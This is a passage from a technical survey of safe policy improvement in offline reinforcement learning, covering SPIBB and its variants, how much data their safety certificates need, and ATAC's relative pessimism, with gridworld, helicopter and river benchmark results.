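Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy falls no more than ζ below the baseline, where

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) × √[ (2/N) × ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) ] − [ Ĵ(π_new) − Ĵ(π_base) ]

V_max is the largest possible size of a return, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Ĵ is the return that the estimated model predicts. (The main text of the paper prints the logarithm outside the square root, but the proof in the appendix has it inside.)

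The expression before the minus sign is an allowance for errors in the model, and the bracket after it is the gain that the model predicts. The predicted gain can't be negative, because the baseline is one of the policies that SPIBB chooses from. If the allowance is 1.5 and the predicted gain is 1, the slack is 0.5. If the predicted gain is 2, the slack is −0.5, so the theorem certifies a gain of 0.5. In practice the slack is rarely negative, because at the thresholds that researchers use, the allowance alone exceeds the whole range of returns.

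Half of the allowance covers the model's error about the new policy, and the other half its error about the baseline. The theorem can limit these errors even though the model's estimates for the marked actions may be badly wrong, because the proof doesn't use those estimates. It uses only free decisions, the ones where the policy chooses an unmarked action. Between one free decision and the next, every allowed policy does exactly what the doctors did. The files therefore show where patients ended up by the next free decision, including those who received a rare drug on the way, and they contain at least N such cases for every unmarked action. This works only if the baseline produced the data, because patients treated by someone else might have ended up elsewhere.

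Plain optimisation has a useful guarantee only if every action has enough records in every state, whereas in SPIBB the analyst chooses N. A higher N reduces the allowance but marks more actions, which leaves less room for a predicted gain. At N = 0 the method is plain optimisation, and at a high enough N it returns the baseline. Engelen and colleagues note that an analyst can compute N from the desired ζ and δ, but in most experiments researchers have set it by trial and error.

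SPIBB has no importance weights to multiply, so the data it needs do not double with each extra decision, as they do for held-out tests. For a given V_max, the allowance grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the problem. But it also grows with the number of states, and the method needs states that recur often enough for their visits to be counted.

### Dropping uncertain actions

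Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower the probability of a marked action but never raise it. It makes no difference in the hospital example, because drug C has the highest estimate and keeps its probability of 0.1. If the four patients had done badly and the estimate were 0.2, SPIBB would still give drug C to a tenth of patients, while the variant would give everyone drug B, for a score of 0.70. The variant would then score 0.05 higher than SPIBB if drug C's true value were 0.2, but 0.025 lower if the four patients had been unlucky and the true value were 0.95.

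The variant has no safety theorem. It no longer treats drug C as the baseline does, so the drug's unknown value doesn't cancel when the two policies are compared. If drugs A and B were equally good, a mistake about drug C would make the variant worse than the baseline.

The variant was still the safer of the two in most of the experiments. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the baselines, which tend to choose better-than-average actions. An action that a competent doctor rarely takes is more likely to be bad, so dropping it on weak evidence is usually right.

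### Several rewards, and games

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend the guarantee to several rewards, so that a harm such as kidney damage can have its own reward. The user chooses each reward's weight in the optimisation, but the new policy must do no worse than the baseline, up to the slack, on every reward. The algorithm enforces this by requiring the policy's estimated advantage over the baseline in each state to be non-negative for every reward.

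The extra rewards require little more data, because the error bounds grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rewards. But they rule out trade-offs, so a policy that greatly reduced relapses but slightly increased kidney damage would not qualify. Satija and colleagues applied the method to hospital records of sepsis to choose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

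*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) also applies the copying rule to multi-agent training, using it to train new game strategies from recorded play. A new strategy departs from the existing mixture of strategies only where the recorded play covers the situation well. It may not be the best reply to the opponents, but it should be no worse than the existing mixture, up to estimation error.

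### Gridworld results

Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a 5 × 5 grid with 25 states and four actions. The agent starts in one corner and earns 1 point for reaching the opposite corner. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time, and backwards 5% of the time. With γ = 0.95, the baseline's expected return was 0.4 and the optimum was 0.6.

They repeated the experiment 100,000 times. Each time, they used the baseline to generate a new dataset of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, trained a policy with each method, and measured each policy's true return. They reported the average return over all runs and the average over the worst 1%, called the 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk).

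Plain optimisation beat the baseline on average, but stayed well below the optimum and did not improve steadily with more data. It quite often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from very large datasets, in which some actions still appeared only once or twice.

The other methods had different problems:

- Maximising the worst-case return did even worse than plain optimisation. The policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal.
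- RaMDP, with its tuned penalty, shared the best average with the SPIBB variant, but some of its runs on small datasets were disastrous.
- Thomas and colleagues' held-out test was nearly safe, but the best setting was δ = 0.9, which amounts to a confidence of 10%.

The SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. Standard SPIBB did slightly worse, and fell below the baseline with a low threshold and only 10 trajectories. With N = 20 both versions were safe, and both came close to the optimum on large datasets. The evidence for SPIBB's safety here is experimental, because the theorem's guarantee is too loose at such thresholds to explain these results.

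### Weak baselines, strong baselines and other people's data

To see when copying the baseline helps, Laroche and colleagues generated random environments with 50 states and four actions, each leading to one of four possible next states. They built baselines whose performance ranged from 10% to 90% of the way from random behaviour to the optimum.

With the weakest baselines, plain optimisation and RaMDP performed best, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Almost any change improves on a nearly random policy, so SPIBB's caution only lowered its performance on small datasets, though it caught up as the data grew.

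With the strongest baselines, the SPIBB variant had the best average, ahead of RaMDP and standard SPIBB, with plain optimisation close behind. Laroche and colleagues count only the two SPIBB methods as safe in the worst 1% of runs. They let a safe policy fall below the baseline by up to half the distance between the baseline and the optimum, because they say the theorem permits some slack. With these baselines, this loss is 5% of the distance between random behaviour and the optimum.

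Plain optimisation can perform better on average than the SPIBB methods even when the baseline is strong. Nadjahi and colleagues built a baseline for one goal in the random environments, then added a second goal that was easier to reach. Plain optimisation and RaMDP then had the highest averages, but unlike the SPIBB methods, they were still unsafe in the worst 1% of runs. The choice of method depends on how much harm a rare bad update would do.

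Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on data that the baseline hadn't collected, which breaks an assumption of the theorem. In the same gridworld, they collected the data with a random policy but still used the old baseline for copying. Random moves cover all the actions evenly, and plain optimisation became safe with 100 trajectories. SPIBB still did clearly better than the other methods, although it wasn't completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were at most 20 trajectories. Standard SPIBB now slightly outperformed the variant, which fits the explanation that the variant benefits from a competent baseline's choice of actions.

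SPIBB also copies a bad baseline's dangerous actions, so Galesloot and colleagues tested it with and without their shield against unsafe actions. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, mostly with baselines that were half sensible rule and half random moves. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, SPIBB without the shield learned policies from small datasets that missed the goal and still took unsafe actions. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it, at every dataset size. With enough data, the two versions generally performed alike.

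### When states never repeat

SPIBB needs counts, but when positions and speeds are continuous, the same state almost never occurs twice. Laroche and colleagues tested a version for such problems on a simulated helicopter. The state is the helicopter's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the actions are nine combinations of thrust. The flight ends with a reward of −1 if the helicopter goes too fast. If it leaves the area, the reward is between −1 and 10, depending on how close it is to a target corner.

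They replaced the counts with *pseudo-counts*. Each record with the same action as the one being considered adds max(0, 1 − d) to the pseudo-count, where d is the distance between the recorded state and the current one. A record from an identical state adds 1, one at a distance of 0.3 adds 0.7, and one at a distance of 1 or more adds nothing.

Their algorithm, SPIBB-DQN, builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict the value of each action. An ordinary DQN trains towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. SPIBB-DQN changes this target to

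r + γ × [ Σ over marked a′ of π_base(a′|s′)·Q(s′, a′) + p_free × max over unmarked a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and p_free is the probability that the baseline gives to all the unmarked actions together. An overestimated value for a rare action now enters the target only with the baseline's small probability, whereas an ordinary DQN would select it as the maximum.

The baseline was a DQN that the researchers stopped training early and then partly randomised. They ran 300 trials for each setting, on datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. An ordinary DQN was clearly worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs averaged −1, the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average with any threshold of at least 1. With thresholds of 8 or more, it also beat the baseline in the worst 10% of runs.

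No theorem covers these results, because the guarantees, as Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge, do not extend to neural networks. The pseudo-counts are also a weakness, since they rely on a distance measure that suits the helicopter task but may not suit others. Researchers have developed more general pseudo-counts to encourage exploration, but Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, report that these aren't reliable enough for pessimism, which requires identifying every uncertain action. A learner that overlooks an unfamiliar state while exploring misses an opportunity, but if SPIBB overlooks one, the optimiser can exploit the error.

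### Estimating the baseline from the data

When the baseline's probabilities are unknown, Simão and colleagues estimate them by counting, and SPIBB copies the estimates. For example, if the doctors gave drug A to 60 of 100 patients in some state, the estimated probability is 0.6.

They prove that this adds a term to the slack:

extra slack = 2R_max/(1 − γ) × √[ (3·S·A + 4·ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) ]

Here n is the number of trajectories, and the total failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. Only more trajectories reduce the extra slack, so raising the threshold N doesn't help. Without this dependence on n, an analyst could take an empty dataset, claim that an optimal policy produced it and get a guarantee of near-optimal performance. A few very long trajectories don't help much either, because the states within one trajectory depend on each other.

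In random environments with strong baselines, estimating the baseline did little harm. Over 250,000 runs, SPIBB had a slightly higher average with an estimated baseline than with the true one, but on very small datasets its bad runs with the estimate were about as bad as those of the estimated baseline alone.

For the helicopter, Simão and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the baseline's choices. They generated 1,000 datasets of each size. The table shows the share of runs that beat the baseline's average return, the average return, and the 1% quantile (the return that 99% of runs exceeded).

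| Method | 3,000 transitions: share, average, 1% quantile | 10,000 transitions: share, average, 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 50%, 2.27, 2.18 | 50%, 2.27, 2.18 |
| SPIBB-DQN, true baseline | 93%, 2.85, 1.90 | 99%, 3.34, 2.39 |
| SPIBB-DQN, imitated baseline | 58%, 2.29, 1.43 | 97%, 2.97, 2.15 |
| RaMDP | 0.6%, 0.37, −0.99 | 88%, 3.16, 0.23 |
| Double-DQN (a refined DQN) | 0.1%, −0.77, −1.00 | 8%, 0.25, −1.00 |

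With 10,000 transitions, RaMDP performed better on average than SPIBB with the imitated baseline, but its bad runs were far worse. RaMDP also did much better than in Laroche and colleagues' study. Simão and colleagues used a penalty of 1, while Laroche and colleagues had tried penalties only up to 0.1 and found none that worked.

With 3,000 transitions, the imitation was poor, averaging 1.47 against the true baseline's 2.27. SPIBB made up the difference but achieved little more. It beat the true baseline in 58% of runs. For comparison, the baseline's own returns vary slightly between evaluations and exceed their average half the time.

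## How much data a useful certificate needs

SPIBB's theorem gives a slack for any threshold N, so it is easy to work out what the thresholds that did well in experiments certify. The 5 × 5 gridworld has 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a largest possible return of 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the allowance for model error is

4/(1 − 0.95) × √[ (2/20) × ln( 2·25·4·2²⁵ / 0.05 ) ] = 80 × 1.60 ≈ 128.

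The analyst may subtract the gain the model predicts, but here that gain is at most 1, so the certificate still permits a loss of at least 127. No policy can lose more than 1 in this task, and even the worst possible policy would therefore satisfy the certificate. Measuring returns from the middle of their range would halve V_max and reduce the allowance to 64, which is no more useful. At the original V_max, the allowance falls to 1 only when N reaches about 328,000.

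### The price of a small slack

To find the threshold for a chosen slack, the analyst can turn the formula round. Nobody knows the predicted gain before training, so the calculation counts it as zero:

N = 32·V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ )

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) applies this formula to a hypothetical problem with four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. With 100 states, the formula requires about 100 million records for each state-action pair that SPIBB is to change.

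That number is the product 32 × 100 × 400 × 78.3. The 100 is (V_max/ζ)², so halving the slack ζ quadruples the data required. The 400 is 1/(1 − γ)², which reflects how errors build up over about 20 decisions; with γ = 0.5 this factor would be 4. The 78.3 is the logarithm, and 69.3 of it comes from the term 2^S. The failure probability δ has little effect, since lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the total by only 6%.

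The hospital in this report's first example would need about as much data to certify a return of at least 13 when the doctors achieve 14. Its returns run from 0 to 20, so V_max is 10 when measured from the midpoint, and a slack of 1 is again a tenth of V_max. If the hospital distinguishes 100 patient states and four drugs, it needs about 101 million monthly visits for each drug in each state where it wants to change the treatment.

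### One draw as a chain of yes-or-no questions

The term 2^S appears because the proof limits the total error in the estimated probabilities of all possible next states. This total is twice the largest error in the probability of any *set* of next states, and 100 states form 2¹⁰⁰ sets. The proof allows for a bad estimate of each set, and the logarithm turns 2¹⁰⁰ into 100 × ln 2, or about 69. The data requirement therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

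Wienhöft and colleagues remove this term by rewriting the problem so that every action has at most two possible results. Suppose a drug leads to remission with probability 0.5, a stable condition with 0.25, relapse with 0.15 and death with 0.1. The same draw can happen as a chain of questions:

1. Does the patient go into remission? Yes, with probability 0.5.
2. If not, is the patient stable? Yes, with probability 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.
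3. If not, does the patient relapse? Yes, with probability 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. Otherwise the patient dies.

The probability of death is still 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Each question after the first becomes an extra state with a single action, no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its old return. The records split in the same way: if 100 patients had the drug, the first question has 100 answers, the second about 50 and the third about 25. The conversion adds no information, and nobody has to carry it out because it is used only in the proof. It changes the formula for the threshold but not the algorithm.

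With two possible results, 2^S becomes 2² = 4. In exchange, the rewritten problem can have up to S²A states, and the proof has to spread δ over all of them. The new formula is

N = 32·V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 8·S²·A² / δ ).

The number of states now appears only inside the logarithm, and no exponential cancels that logarithm. The table gives both thresholds for the same hypothetical problem.

| States | Original SPIBB bound | Two-successor bound |
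|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million |
| 10,000 | 8.9 billion | 33 million |

With ten times as many states, the newer bound requires about 6 million more records per state-action pair, while the original requires nearly ten times as many. Wienhöft and colleagues report that the newer bound reduces the data needed by a factor of 10 for around 100 states, but their formulas give a factor of 4.8 at that size and reach 10 only at about 250 states. The original bound requires less data when a problem has few states and very many actions.

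They also derive a second version, which treats each question as the toss of a biased coin and computes the plausible range of its probability more exactly. This lowers the figure for 100 states to about 16 million. One step in the proof of the first version may need more work, because it bounds the error in the answer to the first question but does not separately bound the errors in the later answers, which rest on fewer records.

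Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that even the lower thresholds are infeasible. In their experiments they therefore chose a threshold for SPIBB by hand, computed its slack, and then ran SPIBB again with the lower thresholds that their bounds allow for the same slack. In the gridworld, the sharpest bound let SPIBB start improving on the baseline with about half as much data. The performance gain is real, but it comes from keeping the slack fixed at a very large value. For N = 20 in the gridworld, the two-successor bound reduces the slack from 128 to about 96.

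### Soft-SPIBB and its failed proof

Soft-SPIBB, the variant from Nadjahi and colleagues, replaces SPIBB's threshold with an error budget. In every state, the new policy has to satisfy

Σ over a of e(s, a) × |π_new(a|s) − π_base(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the budget and e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Changing the probability of a rare action uses up the budget faster.

In the earlier example with three drugs, drug A had 60 records, drug B had 30 and drug C had 4. For simplicity, let e = 1/√n and let the budget be 0.1. The policy can then move up to 0.32 of the probability from A to B, or up to 0.16 from A to C. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 could move all of A's probability to B, but none to C.

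The first of Nadjahi and colleagues' two safety theorems limits the loss to εV_max/(1 − γ), but applies only if, in every state, the new policy's actions have a non-negative estimated advantage over the baseline on average. Their algorithms meet this condition if they stop after one round of improvement, but not in general. The second theorem replaces the condition with an assumption that, from any state and action, the average error bound at the next step is less than 1/γ times the current one. With γ = 0.95, the bound may grow by at most about 5% per step on average.

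*Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Scholl, 2021) showed that this assumption fails, and Scholl and colleagues published the counterexample. It has one starting state with a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. Suppose 100 patients receive a treatment and end up in four conditions, 25 in each. The error bound is proportional to 1/√100 = 0.1 at the start and 1/√25 = 0.2 afterwards, so it doubles. An uneven split would make the average bound larger. In general, the bound grows by a factor of at least √n, so for γ = 0.95 two outcomes are enough to break the assumption.

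The counterexample is an ordinary case, since almost any treatment has more than one possible outcome. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere. They note that two later works repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB was provably safe.

Scholl and colleagues then repaired the first theorem, which had its own flaw. Its proof applied Hoeffding's inequality, which concerns averages of independent observations, to values computed from the estimated model, which are not such averages. They instead estimate the value of each action in each state by averaging the returns that followed it in the records. Their corrected algorithm, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and adds a rule that the new policy's average estimated action value must be at least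 as high as the baseline's in every state.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy then falls no more than εG_max/(1 − γ) below the baseline, where G_max is the largest possible size of a return. The proof uses the performance difference lemma. At each decision, the added rule ensures that the estimated advantage is at least zero, and the budget limits the error in that estimate to εG_max. Summing the discounted errors over time gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

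The theorem also requires independent returns for each state and action. Returns from separate patients meet this condition, but returns from neighbouring steps of one long trajectory do not, because they overlap. The theorem certifies only a limit on the loss, not a gain.

### Bounds and results on the Wet Chicken river

Scholl and colleagues tested how useful such bounds are on Wet Chicken, a standard problem about a boat on a 5 × 5 river. The reward rises from 0 to 4 as the boat gets closer to a waterfall, but a boat that goes over the edge starts again upstream. The boat has five actions. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, returns lie between 0 and 80. The optimal policy averages 43.1 and a random one 20.7. The baseline paddles towards the middle of the river but acts at random a fifth of the time, and it averages 29.5.

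For SPIBB, the paper reports a threshold of 1,832,114 records per state-action pair, with a slack of 8 and δ = 0.05. Those values actually give about 2.07 million when V_max, which is 20, is squared as it should be. The printed number corresponds to δ = 0.95, which is the confidence level rather than the failure probability. With either threshold, SPIBB would return the baseline unless it had far more than 10 million observations of a river with 25 states, so the paper left it out of the test.

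The experiment compared three methods. Two were versions of Adv-Soft-SPIBB, one with an error bound from Hoeffding's inequality and the other with a bound that also uses the variance of the observed returns. With G_max = 40 and a budget of 0.01, both have a slack of 0.01 × 40/0.05 = 8 and so guarantee a return of 21.5. The third was DUIPI, an older algorithm that estimates the variance of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from that value. Its guarantee depends on the data. The table shows the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs next to the guaranteed return.

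| Steps of data | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, variance-based | Guarantee for both | DUIPI | Guarantee for DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

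A guarantee of 21.5 is only slightly above the 20.7 of a boat that moves at random. More data does not raise the guarantee, because the user fixes the slack in advance, but it lets the policy move further from the baseline within that slack. With δ = 0.01, the Hoeffding version can shift about 11% of the probability from one action to another if each has 10,000 records. A complete switch takes about 810,000 records of each. Raising the guarantee to 25.5 reduces the 1%-CVaR at a million steps from 32.1 to 30.9 in the Hoeffding version and from 35.4 to 33.2 in the other version.

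DUIPI is the only method in the table that certifies a gain. Its guarantee equals the baseline's return at 100,000 steps and exceeds that return by 7.7 at 500,000, which is more than half the gap between the baseline and the optimum. But the guarantee depends on how accurate its approximations are. DUIPI treats errors in different action values as uncorrelated, assumes the values are normally distributed, and uses a first-order approximation to carry uncertainty from one state to the next. The guarantees of all three methods held in every run, although the settings allowed them to fail in 1% of runs.

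When Scholl and colleagues tuned the same algorithms for performance alone, the best settings were far from those a useful certificate needs. SPIBB did best on this river with a threshold of 7, about 300,000 times lower than the certificate requires. Adv-Soft-SPIBB did best with a budget of 1 and δ = 1. With that budget, its certificate permits a loss of 800 on a scale that ends at 80, and with that δ, even this bound may fail every time. In these tests, methods that lower the value of uncertain actions had the best averages, while methods that restrict the policy generally had the best 1%-CVaR when data were scarce. The best of the SPIBB family was a version of Soft-SPIBB that counts only increases in an action's probability against its budget, and it has no safety theorem.

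### Using what the analyst already knows

The formulas so far assume that each state-action pair has to be learned separately. If the analyst knows something about how the environment works, one record can inform the estimates for many pairs.

Simão studies *factored* problems, in which a state consists of several variables and each variable depends on only a few others. For example, ten yes-or-no symptoms make 1,024 states. But if each symptom's value next month depends only on the drug and two current symptoms, the analyst has four situations to learn for each symptom and drug. On average, each situation covers a quarter of that drug's records, while each of the 1,024 states covers about one in a thousand. Simão reports that algorithms that use this structure need orders of magnitude less data to find better policies.

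Engelen and colleagues pool the records of actions that share the same unknown probabilities. In their version of the gridworld, the chance of slipping is the same for every move from every square, so 100 pairs of state and action share one count. This cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in the gridworld and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent.

They also remove actions that cannot be optimal before looking at any data. They delete an action if the best return it could lead to, with every chance event in the agent's favor, is lower than the return the agent can guarantee from the same state with every chance event against it. This test requires knowing the rewards and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. It reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude in some environments and not at all in others. A more exact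 test that uses the algebraic form of the probabilities was impractical. On the 25-state gridworld, one solver took six hours and removed no actions, and another had not finished after twelve.

Pooling reduces the number of visits each pair needs to reach a threshold, but doesn't lower the threshold. If 100 pairs shared a count, a threshold of 21 million would still require about 210,000 records per pair. Pooling also spreads errors, because an inaccurate estimate affects every pair that shares it. In three of the five environments, some of Engelen and colleagues' runs fell below the baseline, and by more with pooling than without.

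They reply that all these losses stayed within the permitted slack. In rock-paper-scissors, that slack was 41.36 with a threshold of 200. The game awards 1 point for a win and subtracts 1 for a loss, so two policies' scores over 20 rounds can differ by at most 40 points. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduced the slack to 19.09. But the opponent's bias is so mild that no policy gains or loses more than about 0.1 points per round on average, so even the smaller slack rules out no policy.

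The shield from Galesloot and colleagues requires three inputs: the unsafe states, the possible transitions, and the states that the agent should reach. For each transition, it computes a range that contains the true probability with high confidence. It then blocks any action whose worst-case risk within these ranges exceeds a limit.

On the 64-state frozen lake, 20 records of an action are enough to estimate its probabilities only to within about 0.49, and narrowing this to 0.05 takes roughly 1,900 records. Much of the shield's benefit on small datasets must therefore come from the map and the list of unsafe states. Galesloot and colleagues show that shielded methods usually reach a given performance with less data, but they report this as learning curves and give no overall number for the saving.

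The certificate for Shielded SPIBB compares its policy with the *shielded* baseline, which may score lower than the original. In some experiments it did, and it got worse as the data grew because narrower ranges let more risky actions meet a fixed limit. If no action in a state meets the limit, the algorithm keeps those closest to it, and the safety guarantee no longer applies. The SPIBB thresholds in these experiments were 3 and 7, which are too low for a useful certificate about returns, even with the shield.

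### What success in tests can replace

Defenders of these methods can point to experiments where they work. SPIBB stayed above the baseline in the worst 1% of gridworld runs at a threshold whose certificate is empty, and in Wet Chicken every method in the table did so at every dataset size. The guarantees are weaker than these results because the theorems have to hold in every environment of a given size. They must therefore cover cases that few real problems resemble, in which all the errors point the same way and each leads to the worst possible future.

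For a single known environment, tests can be more informative than a certificate. If a bound holds in all of 10,000 independent runs, its failure rate there is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, far below a δ of 5%. But the researchers could count failures only because their simulator gave them the true return of each policy. The hospital has one set of records and cannot rerun its environment, so test results apply to it only as far as its problem resembles the benchmarks.

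The evidence on how well settings carry over from one environment to another is mixed. Scholl and colleagues' best SPIBB thresholds were similar, at 10 in random environments and 7 in Wet Chicken. But some of Engelen and colleagues' runs fell below the baseline even with a threshold of 200, ten times the one that was safe in the original gridworld. For RaMDP, which lowers the rewards of rare actions, Scholl and colleagues' best penalty was 0.05 in random environments and 2 in Wet Chicken, and the larger rewards in Wet Chicken explain only part of that difference.

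Tests can therefore help an analyst choose a method and threshold, and can expose a method that fails, but they cannot provide a failure probability for a new environment. An analyst who needs that probability can use SPIBB to propose a policy and then certify it on held-out records. With one to five decisions per patient, this certification needs thousands or tens of thousands of records, while SPIBB's own certificate requires millions for each state and action.

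## Guarantees with learned value functions

Counting visits also fails when states are camera images, text or patient records with forty measurements, because such states almost never repeat. SPIBB-DQN uses pseudo-counts instead, but no theorem guarantees that the resulting policy does no worse than the baseline.

Methods with guarantees for such problems learn a *value function* f(s, a), often a neural network, which predicts the return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Training on one patient's record also changes the predictions for similar patients. The set of functions that training can produce is called the *function class*. The guarantees depend on assumptions about which functions this class contains and no longer require a minimum number of visits to each state.

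### Relative and absolute pessimism

Many value functions fit the same records, and they differ most on actions that the records rarely contain. A pessimistic method evaluates each policy by the worst of these functions. Under *absolute pessimism*, this is the function that predicts the lowest return for the policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common version that, like RaMDP, penalises actions with few records.

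Pessimistic methods are appealing because they need less data coverage than plain optimisation, which is reliable only if the data cover every policy it might choose. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that a pessimistic method can learn a policy about as good as any that the data cover well, even if the data don't cover the others.

But absolute pessimism can still do worse than the baseline. Suppose an overcautious setting gives the doctors' rule a pessimistic value of 11, when its true return is 14. A rival rule has a pessimistic value of 12 and a true return of 12.5. Both values are valid lower bounds, but the method picks the rival because its value is higher, and the hospital's return falls by 1.5.

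*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposes *relative pessimism*, which scores a policy by its worst-case difference from the baseline. The baseline's difference from itself is zero under every value function, so an overcautious setting can't lower the baseline's score. Petrik and colleagues used the same fact for problems with countable states.

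### The actor and the critic

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, ATAC, trains two functions against each other. The *actor* is the new policy π, and the *critic* is a value function f. The algorithm computes two quantities from the records, each of which contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′:

L(π, f) = average of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

E(π, f) = average of [ f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π) ]², minus a correction for chance

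Here f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions that π might take in s. L is the actor's advantage over the recorded actions, as estimated by the critic. A correct value function equals, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. E is the squared *Bellman error*, which measures how far the critic departs from this equality in the data.

The correction is needed because identical patients can have different outcomes, so even the true value function has some squared error. The algorithm estimates this unavoidable error as the smallest squared error any function in the class achieves in predicting r + γf(s′, π), and subtracts it.

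Training repeats two steps:

1. For the current policy, find the critic that minimises L + βE.
2. Change the policy to increase L under that critic.

The user sets the weight β to zero or any positive number. A small β allows the critic to be very unfavourable to the new policy even if the critic contradicts the recorded rewards, while a large β forces it to fit the data closely.

### Why the result is no worse than the baseline

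The proof first assumes unlimited data. It uses the performance difference lemma with the two policies swapped:

(1 − γ) × [ J(π) − J(π_base) ] = L(π, Q_π)

where Q_π is the true value function of the new policy. In the lemma's earlier form, the states came from the new policy, which the records may not cover. Here they come from the baseline, which produced the records. The difficulty is now that nobody knows Q_π, and the critic deals with this in three steps:

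1. Q_π has no Bellman error, so L(π, Q_π) = L(π, Q_π) + βE(π, Q_π).
2. If Q_π is in the function class, it is one of the critics that the algorithm could have chosen. The chosen critic f minimises L + βE, so L(π, f) + βE(π, f) can't be larger than the value in step 1.
3. Since βE(π, f) is never negative, L(π, f) can't be larger either. It is therefore a lower bound on (1 − γ) times the true gain.

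L is zero for the baseline under any critic, because f(s, π) and f(s, a) have the same average when π is the baseline. If the policy class contains the baseline, the highest lower bound is therefore at least zero, and the policy that attains it has a true return at least as high as the baseline's. This argument holds for every β.

### The pessimism weight as a dial

With β = 0, the rewards do not affect the critic. If the function class is rich enough, some critic rates any departure from the baseline as harmful, so the actor does best by copying the baseline. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe imitation learning as the most pessimistic form of offline reinforcement learning.

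The earlier example with three drugs shows what happens as β rises. With a single decision and a critic that can take any values, the solution is

new probability = old probability × [ 1 + β × (drug's estimated value − baseline's estimated average) ]

as long as no probability becomes negative. The doctors prescribe drugs A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The estimated values are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95, and the first two are correct. For simplicity, assume that each drug's share of the records matches the doctors' probabilities.

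| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Return if C is worth 0.95 | Return if C is worth 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.605 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.54, 0.33, 0.13 | 0.626 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.29, 0.44, 0.27 | 0.711 | 0.507 |
| Very large | 0, 0, 1 | 0.950 | 0.200 |

Every positive β improves on the doctors if the estimate for drug C is right, but every positive β in the table does worse than they do if it is wrong. The loss is slight at β = 1 but grows with β, and a very large β loses more than half of the doctors' return. SPIBB would avoid this problem by leaving drug C's probability unchanged when there are too few records. In this example, as long as all three probabilities stay positive, ATAC's loss is at most β/4 times the average squared error of the estimates. That error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, so β can safely increase as the data grow.

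### The finite-sample theorems

Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With high probability, the new policy falls below the baseline by at most a constant times

V_max/(1 − γ) × √(d/n) + β·V_max²·d / ((1 − γ)n)

plus an error term for imperfect optimisation. V_max is the largest possible return, and d measures the complexity of the function and policy classes. For finite classes, d is roughly the logarithm of the number of functions times the number of policies, plus ln(1/δ). The shortfall goes to zero as the data grow if β grows more slowly than n.

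A second theorem, on improvement, shows that if β is proportional to n^(2/3), ATAC does at least as well as any policy that the data cover well, up to a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3). Halving this gap takes eight times as many records. This β is within the safe range, but it makes the second term of the safety bound shrink only as 1/n^(1/3). With β no larger than about √n, the whole bound shrinks as 1/√n.

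These theorems show how the permitted loss shrinks, but they don't give a useful guarantee for neural networks. ATAC's critics have hidden layers of 256 units, so the connections between two of these layers alone have about 65,000 weights. If d is at least that large, then with a million records and γ = 0.99 the first term is about 26 times V_max, ignoring the unknown constant. A policy can't lose more than V_max, so a bound this large doesn't rule out any possible loss.

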